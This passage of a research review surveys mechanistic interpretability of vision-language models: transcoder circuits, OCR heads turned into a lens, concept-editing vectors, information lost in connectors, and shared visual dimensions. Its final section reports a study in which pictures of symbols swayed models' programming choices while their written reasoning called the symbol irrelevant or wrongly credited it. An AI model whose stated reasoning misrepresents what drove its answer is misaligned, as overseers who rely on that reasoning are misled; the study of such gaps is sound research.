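Even a good description of what a vector contains doesn't explain how the model turns that content into an answer. If a visual token is labelled "squirrel", we still don't know which parts of the language model use it, how they combine it with the question, or how the answer would change if the token were different. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break a network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposals, starting again when a test fails. The aim is to understand the mechanism well enough to predict the model's behaviour, including on untested inputs.

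### Six requirements

For the link between vision and language, this aim leads to six requirements:

| Requirement | For the squirrel photograph | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights and activations | Can we inspect and change every vector between the patch and the answer? | Yes, for open models |
| A choice of units | Are the parts neurons, attention heads or dictionary directions? | Several rival choices |
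| A rule for combining units | How much do "tail" and "fur" add to "squirrel"? | Only for one prompt at a time |
| The components that read the units | Which parts carry "squirrel" from the patch to the answer? | Known for a few tasks |
| Coverage of most inputs | Does the account also hold for buses, charts and X-rays? | Mostly missing |
| Predictions that survive intervention | If we replace "squirrel" with "bus", does the answer change as predicted? | Often, for single objects |

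Researchers disagree about which units to use. Sharkey and colleagues argue against neurons and attention heads because a single one often responds to several unrelated things, and against layers because one representation may span several of them. Learned dictionaries have problems too. When GPT-4 ran on vectors rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million directions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary also describes the vectors rather than the weights, where the computation takes place. Cammarata has more recently argued for returning to neurons, but this remains in dispute.

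*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* provides an explicit rule for combining units. The team trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what a block of neurons does to its input instead of rebuilding the input. For a given prompt, the team held the attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed, so that effects simply add up. An active feature s then contributes

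A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

to a later feature t, where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the strength of the link. If "bushy tail" has an activity of 3 and a link of 0.4 to "squirrel", it contributes 1.2. The total input to "squirrel" is the sum of all such contributions, including an error term for whatever the transcoders miss.

This sum is valid only for that prompt, and it can't explain why the model paid attention to the tail. People also had to interpret the features and group them by hand. The team tested its interventions on a version of Gemma in which transcoders replaced the original neurons, and judged the results by inspection. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to captions and reports that nouns and adjectives depend on a small subset of image regions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*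 (2026) proposes a general standard for combining parts, which favours the shortest explanation that stays faithful to the model, but it leaves describing and validating the parts to other work.

### Heads that transcribe printed words

Attention heads are natural candidates for the components that read visual tokens. Each attention operation runs many heads in parallel. A head selects positions to read from, then writes a transformed version of their contents into the current position.

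*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, by Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (September 2026), identifies such heads through optical character recognition (OCR), the transcription of printed words. This task has the advantage of a single right answer. The printed letters b-i-r-d can only yield "bird", while a photograph of a bird could also reasonably yield "animal" or "feathers".

The researchers placed random English words on photographs and asked four vision-language models to transcribe them. They applied the logit lens to the output of each head h in each layer ℓ, just before the model gave its answer:

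s(ℓ, h) = average of LogitLens( W_O z )[w]

Here z is the head's output, W_O is the matrix that converts it to the length of the model's vectors, and [w] selects the probability of the printed word w. A head scores highly if its output alone gives the printed word a high probability. The average covers 1,024 images.

To test whether the models need these heads, the researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring ones with their average outputs. When they did this for the top 10% of heads, the models could no longer transcribe at all. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads from late layers did less damage.

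The same heads also respond to things that aren't text. Forcing the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing made the model output "feathers", and redirecting them to a branch made it output "branch". The heads also behave this way without being forced. In a picture with subtitles and a mouse, the two top-scoring heads of Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitles when the task was to transcribe them, and to the mouse when the question was about the animal.

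### Turning the heads into a lens

Forcing heads to attend to one patch at a time is slow, so Feucht and colleagues combined the heads' weights into a single matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over the top 10% of heads

lens(a) = softmax( W_U norm( L a ) )

A head uses the matrix W_V to extract information from the position it attends to. The product L a is what the selected heads would together output if each attended only to the vector a. The second formula applies the logit lens to L a instead of a. This is an approximation because it applies heads from late layers to vectors from early ones and skips any further processing of their output.

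For a patch of sky in Qwen3-VL-8B, this verbalization lens returned "cloud" at the language model's input, where the logit lens returned mostly noise. The researchers also tested both lenses on COCO photographs, using the highest probability assigned to an object's name at any patch as a measure of whether the object was present. The new lens separated photographs with and without the object almost perfectly at every layer. The logit lens separated them less well, and its probabilities were clearly higher for present objects only in late layers. The selection of heads matters, since summing the weights of all heads had a weaker effect than summing those of the selected ones.

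The verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on the other three models, using the GPT-5 judge that Krojer and colleagues used for LatentLens. The 40.5-point gap may overstate the verbalization lens's advantage, because a few caption vectors matched nearly every image on some models, including LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues did not correct this problem until November.

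The lens is much worse at showing where an object is. The researchers marked every patch where the probability of the object's name exceeded a chosen threshold, then compared the marked area with the object's true area. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area both cover divided by the area at least one covers. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds.

| Measure and model | Logit lens | Same number of random heads | Verbalization lens |
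|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| IoU, Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.223 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| Average precision, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.374 | 0.302 | 0.407 |
| Average precision, Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.462 | 0.224 | 0.463 |

Objects covered 15.7% of the patches on average, so marking every patch would give an IoU of about 0.16. A score of 0.190 is barely better. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some background patches store information about the whole image. If so, the word "dog" on a patch may mean only that there is a dog somewhere in the picture.

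### Turning an ant into an iPod

To find out whether the models use what the lens reads, the researchers ran it in reverse. For a concept c with the output vector u_c, they looked for the vector that the selected heads would turn into u_c:

v_c = L⁺ u_c

L⁺ is a pseudo-inverse of L. An exact inverse would hugely amplify directions that the heads barely read, so the researchers kept only the strongest directions, which account for 60% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). They then edited every image-patch vector a at every layer:

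λ = (a · v_old) / ‖v_old‖²

a′ = a − λ v_old + αλ v_new

The number λ measures how much of the old concept the vector contains. If it contains none, λ is zero and the vector stays the same. The constant α sets how much of the new concept replaces the old.

After the researchers replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described the photograph as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". In tests on 256 photographs with randomly chosen replacements, these vectors worked better for making the replacements than the words' own rows in the unembedding matrix. This is good evidence that information the heads can read influences the model's descriptions.

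But the edits left some information about the original object in place. The model described the iPod as having a "glossy, reddish-brown finish", which came from the ant. When "cucumber" replaced "hare", the model described a "Snowshoe cucumber", keeping part of the animal's name. Edits worked best with α above 1, and the ant example used 4. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the new concept may have to outweigh information about the old one that v_old doesn't capture.

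The study therefore meets some of the six requirements. It identifies the heads that read visual tokens, and its predictions hold up under intervention. Its rule for combining the heads is a plain sum, and its coverage is limited. When the researchers removed the heads from Qwen3-VL-2B and asked it ordinary questions about photographs, it answered yes-or-no and counting questions as well as before. Its answers to other questions were slightly worse than when they removed random heads. So much of what the model does with images must bypass these heads or survive their loss. Even the transcription task covers a narrow range, since Qwen3-VL-8B read 93% of words printed on photographs but only 5% of those on a white background.

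The study also begins at the language model's input, possibly because the developers of all four models trained the vision encoder together with the rest. It therefore doesn't explain how the vision encoder and connector make "cloud" available to the heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) supports the view that no small group of heads transfers all the image information to the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing any one head made little difference for most images, and the logit lens could not turn the outputs of a few of the influential heads into relevant words.

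### From an object's patches to the answer

Another approach is to follow one object's information through the model. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, did this for LLaVA 1.5, which has 576 visual tokens per image. They replaced selected tokens with an average visual token and counted how often the model stopped recognising an object. They tested recognition by asking the model to describe the image, say whether the object was present, and answer open questions such as "What is on the bed?"

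| Tokens replaced | Average number | Object missing from description | "Yes" became "No" | Open question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| The object's own and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Those with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

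The gradient scores estimate how strongly each token affects the model's "yes" answer. Replacing the tokens in and around the object disrupted the model's answers more than replacing a larger number of tokens with high scores, so most of the information about an object is near its place in the picture, though not only in the object's own patches. The unusually long vectors belong to background patches that may summarise the whole image, but the model hardly depended on them here. Neo and colleagues only used photographs in which the model failed to name the object once noise covered it, so the results don't apply to objects that the model can guess from the surroundings.

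Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how information reaches the answer. When they stopped the last position, where the answer appears, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15–24, the model kept 82% of its performance on 100 open questions. Blocking the same attention in early layers had no effect. They conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers.

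However, the model kept 67% of its performance with this connection blocked in every layer, whereas replacing the same tokens made it fail on 87% of the questions. Much of the information must therefore take an indirect route, perhaps through the words of the question. One proposed route, a summary in the last row of visual tokens, seems unimportant, because blocking attention to that row changed nothing.

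Neo and colleagues also found labels that the model apparently doesn't use. In a photograph of apples, the logit lens returned numbers on background patches, as if they held a count of the objects. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens. The researchers suspect such numbers are by-products of the language model's processing.

### The same task with different components

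If a photograph of bananas and the words "banana banana" have similar representations, we might expect the model to count both with the same components. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this on counting and four other tasks, each with an image version and a text version. For each version, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that could do most of the work. They measured this with

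F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. D_circuit is this difference when the components outside the circuit receive the activity they would have for a different prompt, and D_none is the difference when every component does. A circuit had to reach an F above 0.8, which took about 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

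In the three models tested, the image and text circuits shared on average only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance. The overlap was close to zero where the model processes the image or its text equivalent, 12% at the words of the question, and 38% at the position of the answer.

Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers swapped parts between the two circuits. The parts that process the question and produce the answer were largely interchangeable, but swapping the parts that process the image or its text equivalent worked no better than substituting random components. Similarity between vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that the model processes them in the same way. Because images have no word positions, the swap ignored where in the input each component had been active, which may explain some of the failure.

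The models usually did worse on the image versions. Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens became more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers, and suspected that this happened too late for the remaining layers to make use of it. They therefore took the visual tokens' vectors from a later layer, inserted them into an earlier one and ran the model from there. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with the text tasks. On a standard set of photograph questions, the three models improved by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

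Processing the tokens twice probably doesn't fully explain the gain, because doing so with text tokens helped less than with image tokens in about 79% of the comparisons. Repeating the procedure on the image made the results worse, probably because the vectors became increasingly unlike those the model processed in training. The figures are for the best of many combinations of layers, so they may be somewhat optimistic. Recognising famous people and landmarks improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, so late alignment can't be the main problem there.

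These results may still be compatible with Feucht and colleagues' finding that words are readable at the input. Nikankin and colleagues compared visual and text tokens within the same layer. According to Krojer and colleagues, early visual tokens are most similar to text vectors from the middle layers, so a same-layer comparison would miss much of the resemblance. Information can also be available to a few heads even if the vectors as a whole point in different directions.

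### Drawing a picture from a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested the correspondence in the opposite direction. They recorded the vector of a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for an image with a similar vector at the same layer. Starting from a plain grey picture, they adjusted it to maximise

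cos( Σᵢ αᵢ (pᵢ − b_image), t − b_text )

Here t is the word's vector and pᵢ is the vector of image patch i. The weights αᵢ favour patches that already resemble the word and lie near the centre. The baseline b_text is an average over 100 other words, and b_image is an average over the patches of the grey picture. These baselines remove what all words or all patches have in common.

This kind of search can easily produce meaningless patterns that happen to give the right vector. To discourage these patterns, the team built each picture from components at many resolutions, and randomly shifted it and added noise during the search. They then showed the finished picture to GPT-5, which had not been used to create it. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the word's vector must have corresponded to something visual.

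At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. However, the question included the category, as in "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?" This makes the result for seasons less impressive, since a random guess among four seasons would be right 25% of the time. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. People also couldn't recognise many of the images. Some images contained the written word instead of the object, which fits the finding that the same heads handle printed words and objects.

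The search failed for famous people and nationalities at every layer, but that doesn't show that there is no correspondence. In Gemma's layers 15 and 20, it failed for nearly all categories. The vectors for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to white noise there than to photographs of fruit, so cosine similarity may be a poor guide in those layers. InternVL3-8B, which the team tested only on animals, showed no such failure. Wybitul and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound. The test also can't show whether the model uses the correspondence when it answers questions.

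### What a successful edit proves

Changing "ant" to "iPod" shows that a direction can affect the output. It doesn't show that no other direction would have worked. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a simple argument. For a small edit αv, the output changes by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output. If some other direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

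J(v + v₀) = Jv

If a model's later layers ignore the second number in a vector, adding (1, 0) has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 5). Measuring only the output therefore can't show which of these directions the model uses for the concept.

In experiments with two language models and five traits, such as politeness, adding a random perpendicular direction of length 1 to the edit barely changed the trait. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because a step of length 1 hardly changes a much longer vector. Directions with exactly no effect may be rare in real models, but many directions with very little effect would cause the same problem in practice.

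An edit can also work through a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a squirrel has the vector (1, 0) and a bus has (−1, 0), so the first number distinguishes them, but the model's answer depends only on the second. Copying the squirrel's whole vector into the bus photograph has no effect, because the second number stays at 0. But copying only the part along the direction (1, 1) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the answer. This direction then looks like the one for "squirrel", although the model never used it to recognise one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such cases an interpretability illusion and argues that edits to the residual stream, such as those that produced the iPod, are less prone to it. Other researchers dispute the paper's interpretation of at least one real example.

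Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of editing part of a vector with the effect of copying all of it in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the part along (1, 1) changes the second number by +1 and the part along (1, −1) changes it by −1, which gives the correct total of zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

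In a film-review task with a small language model, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole vector did. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excess to training that rewards the largest possible effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared. A bigger effect is therefore not, by itself, better evidence that a direction is the right one.

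Feucht and colleagues derived their directions from the heads' weights rather than training them to produce a large effect, though they did try several edit sizes before choosing one. Their edit could be compared with copying all the visual tokens from a photograph of a real iPod. If the two resulting descriptions differed in more than the background, the "iPod" direction would be incomplete. The label also needs testing against alternatives, as it does when researchers edit the text of a natural language autoencoder. If the direction stands for small electronic devices in general, removing it from a photograph of a digital camera should make the model less likely to mention the camera, whereas removing a direction specific to iPods should leave the description almost unchanged.

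## What is lost when the vectors are put into words?

Information from a photograph can be lost at three points as it is translated into words. The connector may discard it, the language model may receive it but not use it, or the model may use it but people have no word for it. The remedy for a missing detail depends on which of these caused the loss.

### What the connector discards

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared image vectors before and after the connectors of three vision-language models. They first measured what share of an image's k nearest neighbours stayed the same. On three collections of photographs, the share was roughly half for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL.

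A connector can change a vector's nearest neighbour without losing information. Suppose a squirrel is at (0, 0), a rabbit at (1, 0) and a bus at (0, 2), so the rabbit is the squirrel's nearest neighbour. If the connector multiplies the first number by 3, the rabbit moves to (3, 0) and the bus becomes the nearest. But dividing the first number by 3 recovers every original vector exactly.

The researchers therefore ran two further tests. With photographs of 200 bird species, they checked how often the five photographs nearest to a given one included the same species. They also trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output, and measured the squared error.

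The neighbour column below is for the bird photographs with k = 100, and the reconstruction errors are for COCO.

| Model | Numbers per image, before / after | Neighbours kept | Same species in nearest five, before / after | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 589,824 / 2,359,296 | 40% | 21.8% / 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 663,552 / 262,144 | 39% | 30.8% / 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 737,280 / 516,096 | 8% | 11.7% / 26.4% | 1.069 |

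Qwen2.5-VL changed the neighbourhoods most, but its connector more than doubled the success rate with birds. Li, Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because its developers kept training the vision encoder together with the rest. LLaVA and Idefics2 got worse at the task, by about a fifth. (The paper's text gives a drop of 41.4% for LLaVA, which doesn't match its own table.)

The reconstruction errors are hard to interpret because a small error shows that the information survived, but a large one may only mean that the reconstruction network failed to learn. If the errors are averages per rescaled number, as their size suggests, then always guessing the average vector would give an error of about 1. Taken at face value, Qwen2.5-VL's error would then mean that its connector destroyed nearly everything, which is implausible for a model that can answer questions about images. The error also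 depends heavily on the type of reconstruction network. On other photographs, a simple network rebuilt LLaVA's vectors with an error of about 0.05, while a transformer given the same input had an error of about 0.23. The researchers used transformers for the other two models, and they acknowledge that they can't tell a lossy connector from a poor reconstruction network.

Differences between patches of the same image are more informative. When asked for the fifth number in a photograph, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8". Patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the largest errors. Across many such questions, LLaVA was less accurate when the errors were large in the patches containing the answer, but not when they were large elsewhere. If the cause were crowded or blurry pictures being harder for both networks, large errors elsewhere should have gone with wrong answers too. The researchers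 found no clear relationship for Qwen2.5-VL.

### What the language model receives but doesn't use

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, asked whether a complete model can do what its own vision encoder makes possible. They used four encoders, each joined to the language model Vicuna by a trained connector, and six tasks that require no background knowledge. In a typical task, one image has a marked point, a second image has points A to D, and the model must say which of the four matches. To test the encoder alone, the researchers picked the point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point. They also ran the complete model with a blank image to see how well it could guess. The table shows accuracy for DINOv2:

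| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match object parts | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match points in one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

In most rows, the complete model did little better with the image than without it. DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five tasks when tested alone, but the system built on it was not the best on any. A vision-language model's score is therefore a poor guide to what its encoder represents.

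The comparison favours the encoder, because Fu and colleagues chose a suitable calculation for each task and trained an extra network for depth, while the complete model had to work out from the question what to compare. But the same calculations mostly still worked on the vectors after the connector and inside the language model, apart from some sharp drops in the last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. The researchers also trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time, and training the language model generally helped most. So for these tasks, the information was available but the language model had not learned to use it.

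More recent studies have found similar gaps. *Sophon* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to five frozen encoders solved a spatial task with 83–85% accuracy, while open models built on those encoders scored 35–55%. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that the slant of a surface can be calculated from the visual tokens, but that the model answers with only a few fixed values. Some information does become harder to read between the encoder and the answer. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), a classifier read the positions of data points in charts perfectly from the encoder, but less accurately from the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about object outlines improves over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

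A language model's expectations can also override what the image shows. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested pictures that contradict a familiar number, as a picture of a five-legged dog would. The researchers trained a classifier at each layer to read the count from the last token of the prompt. The Qwen models sometimes gave the familiar number instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these errors for the 3-billion-weight version and 62.5% for the 7-billion-weight version, the classifier at some reliable middle layer had given the true count a probability above 50%. Later layers favoured the familiar number. The classifiers were small neural networks, so they may have extracted a count that the model itself never computes.

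This kind of loss seems repairable. *DepthLM* reports that ordinary training on text answers can make a vision-language model as accurate as specialised vision models at estimating distances. The language model isn't always the weak point. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual representations by restricting how patches exchange information, and found that the language model could largely make up for the deficiency.

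### Visual tokens without content

Some vectors contain little to translate. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) grouped LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens from 10,000 photographs by similarity and found three kinds. "Sink" tokens are almost identical in every image and either receive unusually high attention or have unusually long vectors. "Dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, also vary little between images and receive little attention from the language model. Only the "alive" tokens, about 60%, carry information specific to the image.

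The researchers then removed each kind and measured the model's average score on several sets of questions. They also report separate scores for locating an object from a description:

| Tokens removed | Average score | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many other tokens, chosen at random | 50.1 | 48.5 |

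Removing the dead tokens improved the scores slightly, so they seem to distract the model. But removing the same number of other tokens lowered the average by only 2.6 points, so an unchanged score alone is weak evidence that a token is empty. The dead tokens' similarity across images is better evidence, because a vector that is the same for a squirrel and a bus can't be used to tell which of them is in the picture. Dead tokens already form in the last layers of CLIP's encoder, so the connector doesn't empty them.

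The alive tokens can hold several kinds of information at once. Fan and colleagues drew objects small enough to fit inside one patch and asked the model about their identity, colour and number. The model recognised only six objects, but for five of them it also gave the right colour and number. When an object differed in colour from its background, the model often named the background's colour.

A one-word label would miss most of this, and the word is often not the object's name. The researchers used the embedding lens to find the top five words for each token within an object's bounding box. These words included the object's annotated name for only about 2% of the tokens at the language model's input and about 10% after the seventh layer. These shares are much lower than those Krojer and colleagues reported, partly because a related word such as "fur" doesn't count as a match.

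### What has no ready word

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a finding that vision-language models rely on names to determine whether two things look the same. A visual difference with no name might therefore have little effect on a model's answer, even if the encoder represents it clearly.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested how much of what vision models represent makes sense to people. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models. For each model, they calculated a similarity Sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for every pair of images, then approximated all the similarities with 50 dimensions:

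Sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ, with w ≥ 0

The number wᵢₖ shows how strongly image i belongs to dimension k. If squirrels and rabbits both have high values on one dimension, that dimension makes them similar. Because every model saw the same images, the researchers could compare dimensions across models without converting any vectors. They paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and calculated a universality score:

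U(k) = average over other models of cos²( wₖ, w′ₖ )

Here wₖ lists the values of all images on dimension k, and w′ₖ is the paired list from another model. Suppose one model gives a squirrel, a rabbit, a bus and a bench the values (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0.1). The squared cosine would be 0.97 with a second model's animal dimension (0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0) and 0.45 with a dimension for brown things (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7). After a correction for chance, the 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Separate decompositions of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of what was achievable.

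People then looked at the 64 images with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions. They said whether the images shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. For about 80% of the most universal dimensions, they said the images shared an object or idea.

The dimensions that many vision models share are also the easiest for people to recognise, which gives some hope for translating shared representations. Learning from captions doesn't seem to be the reason. In a comparison of nine models trained on the same collection, those trained with captions, as CLIP was, did not have significantly more universal dimensions than those trained on images alone. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the more universal half of a model's dimensions also predicted their choice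 better than the other half did (42% of the time against 37%, with 33% expected by chance). But the study compared vision models only with each other, and vision and language models agree less on fine detail than vision models do among themselves.

The result may look tidier than it is because the images show objects with everyday names, which makes the dimensions that separate them easy to label. Mahner and colleagues also note that most available models were built for tasks that people find useful, and that their method can't separate concepts stored in superposition. Some of the 78% may therefore be mixtures of ordinary concepts rather than single concepts unfamiliar to people.

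The remaining, model-specific dimensions aren't just noise, however. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest explained the model's similarities between images. Universal and model-specific dimensions mattered about equally. A translation limited to the universal dimensions would be easier to read but omit a large part of how each model arranges images. The model-specific dimensions might also account for some of the variance that text descriptions of vectors leave unexplained.

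### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume too much. Calling a neuron that responds to positive film reviews "sentiment" suggests that the model's concept is the same as ours, and a new word would help us remember that the two may differ.

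Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions in existing words may be able to explain almost anything, but they consider them impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time, and they couldn't easily form words like "houseboat".

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. It uses preference training on pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the new word. In one experiment, the team trained a word for variety and asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses included a given correct number only about 20% of the time on average, whereas ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

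That experiment taught the model a human concept. To capture one of the model's own concepts, the team used Gemma's ratings of its own answers to train a word for what Gemma treats as a good response. Gemma rated responses to "extremely good" requests with this word at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and responses to "extremely not good" requests at 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, it refused on safety grounds. A person can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, but they learn it by reading the responses, and it is easy to express in ordinary words. The new word refers to a vector, and as Hewitt and colleagues point out, being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. None of their experiments involved images.

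### Concepts taught by example

In chess, too, human vocabulary describes only part of what a strong model represents. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper layers.

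Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first version 2023). They used convex optimization to find vectors that represent concepts, then kept the concepts that another version of the program could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

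Four grandmasters, all world champions in some form of chess, then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, although they did not learn every concept. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style.

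The researchers used puzzles to avoid putting the concepts into words. One could object that they taught the concepts without translating them. A grandmaster who finds the right move may be unable to say why it is right, which would leave other people with no explanation to check or use in an argument.

The objection goes too far if it rules out all learning by example, since children learn "red" and "squirrel" in much the same way. Those words are useful because people agree on how they apply to new cases and can combine them with other words. The puzzles tested the grandmasters on new cases, but not whether they agreed on a concept or could pass it on. The grandmasters may also have learned a different rule that happens to lead to the same moves. Schut and colleagues drew graphs linking the new concepts to familiar ones, which begins to describe them. So far, though, the concepts can be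 taught to experts but have not been translated into language. To show that they had been, a trained grandmaster would have to explain a concept to another player in words alone, and that player would then have to solve new puzzles.

The same distinction applies to the visual dimensions that people found meaningless. Mahner and colleagues' raters saw 64 examples of each, without practice or feedback, so their failure to see a pattern doesn't prove that none can be learned. Researchers could train people to predict which new photographs score highly on a dimension by telling them after each guess whether they were right. A coined word for the dimension would have a meaning people could share if they learned to do this reliably, but would otherwise only label a list of numbers.

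## Why does reading these vectors matter for understanding behaviour?

A model's answer, and any reasoning it writes beforehand, may not reveal how an image affected the answer. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a picture of a red heart can change how a model writes a computer program, often without the model mentioning the heart's influence. Reading the vectors might reveal such influences. So far, researchers have mostly used internal readings to address a more familiar problem, where models describe objects that aren't in the picture.

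### A red heart and a computer program

The researchers gave three commercial models a standard programming exercise, which was to visit every item in a branching data structure in order. A program can do this by recursion, where a function calls itself, or by iteration, where it repeats steps in a loop. Both are correct. The prompt included a picture of a coloured shape and told the model to look at it. The researchers collected 20 solutions per picture and calculated the picture's effect:

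Δ = P(recursion with the image) − P(recursion without it)

The experiment covered 24 shapes in 12 colours, 288 symbols in all. The last two columns of the table show how well a symbol's effect correlated with the effect of a written description of it, and with the model's answer when asked whether the symbol meant recursion or iteration.

| Model | Recursion without image | With a strong symbol | Correlation with caption's effect | Correlation with stated meaning |
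|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% (red heart) | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% (red heart) | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 90% (yellow checkmark) | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The heart moved Claude towards recursion as effectively as an explicit instruction to use it. Some symbols with a more obvious link to recursion, such as branching arrows, which resemble a function splitting a problem into parts, did not move Claude towards it.

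The low correlations with captions suggest that the words "red heart" don't explain the effect. Random noise and ordinary photographs had no effect on Claude or GPT-5.4 and slightly reduced recursion in Gemini, so the cause isn't just the presence of an image. Rotating a symbol greatly weakened the effect, as did shuffling its pixels, which keeps its colours but destroys its shape. The models therefore seem to respond to a recognisable shape. The influence extends beyond programming. For example, hearts and pink shapes made all three models write more poetically.

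### What the models' reasoning left out

When a symbol had an effect of at least ten percentage points, 71.5% of Gemini's solutions came with written reasoning that described the symbol as irrelevant, and 25% with reasoning that treated it as relevant. By contrast, when a symbol had no effect, 74.7% of GPT-5.4's reasoning texts described it as having determined the choice.

The 71.5% figure probably overstates how often Gemini's reasoning was wrong. With 20 solutions and a baseline of 40%, about half of the symbols with no effect would differ from the baseline by ten points or more by chance, and reasoning that dismissed such a symbol would be correct. Chance can't explain a change from never using recursion to always using it, as happened with Claude and GPT-5.4.

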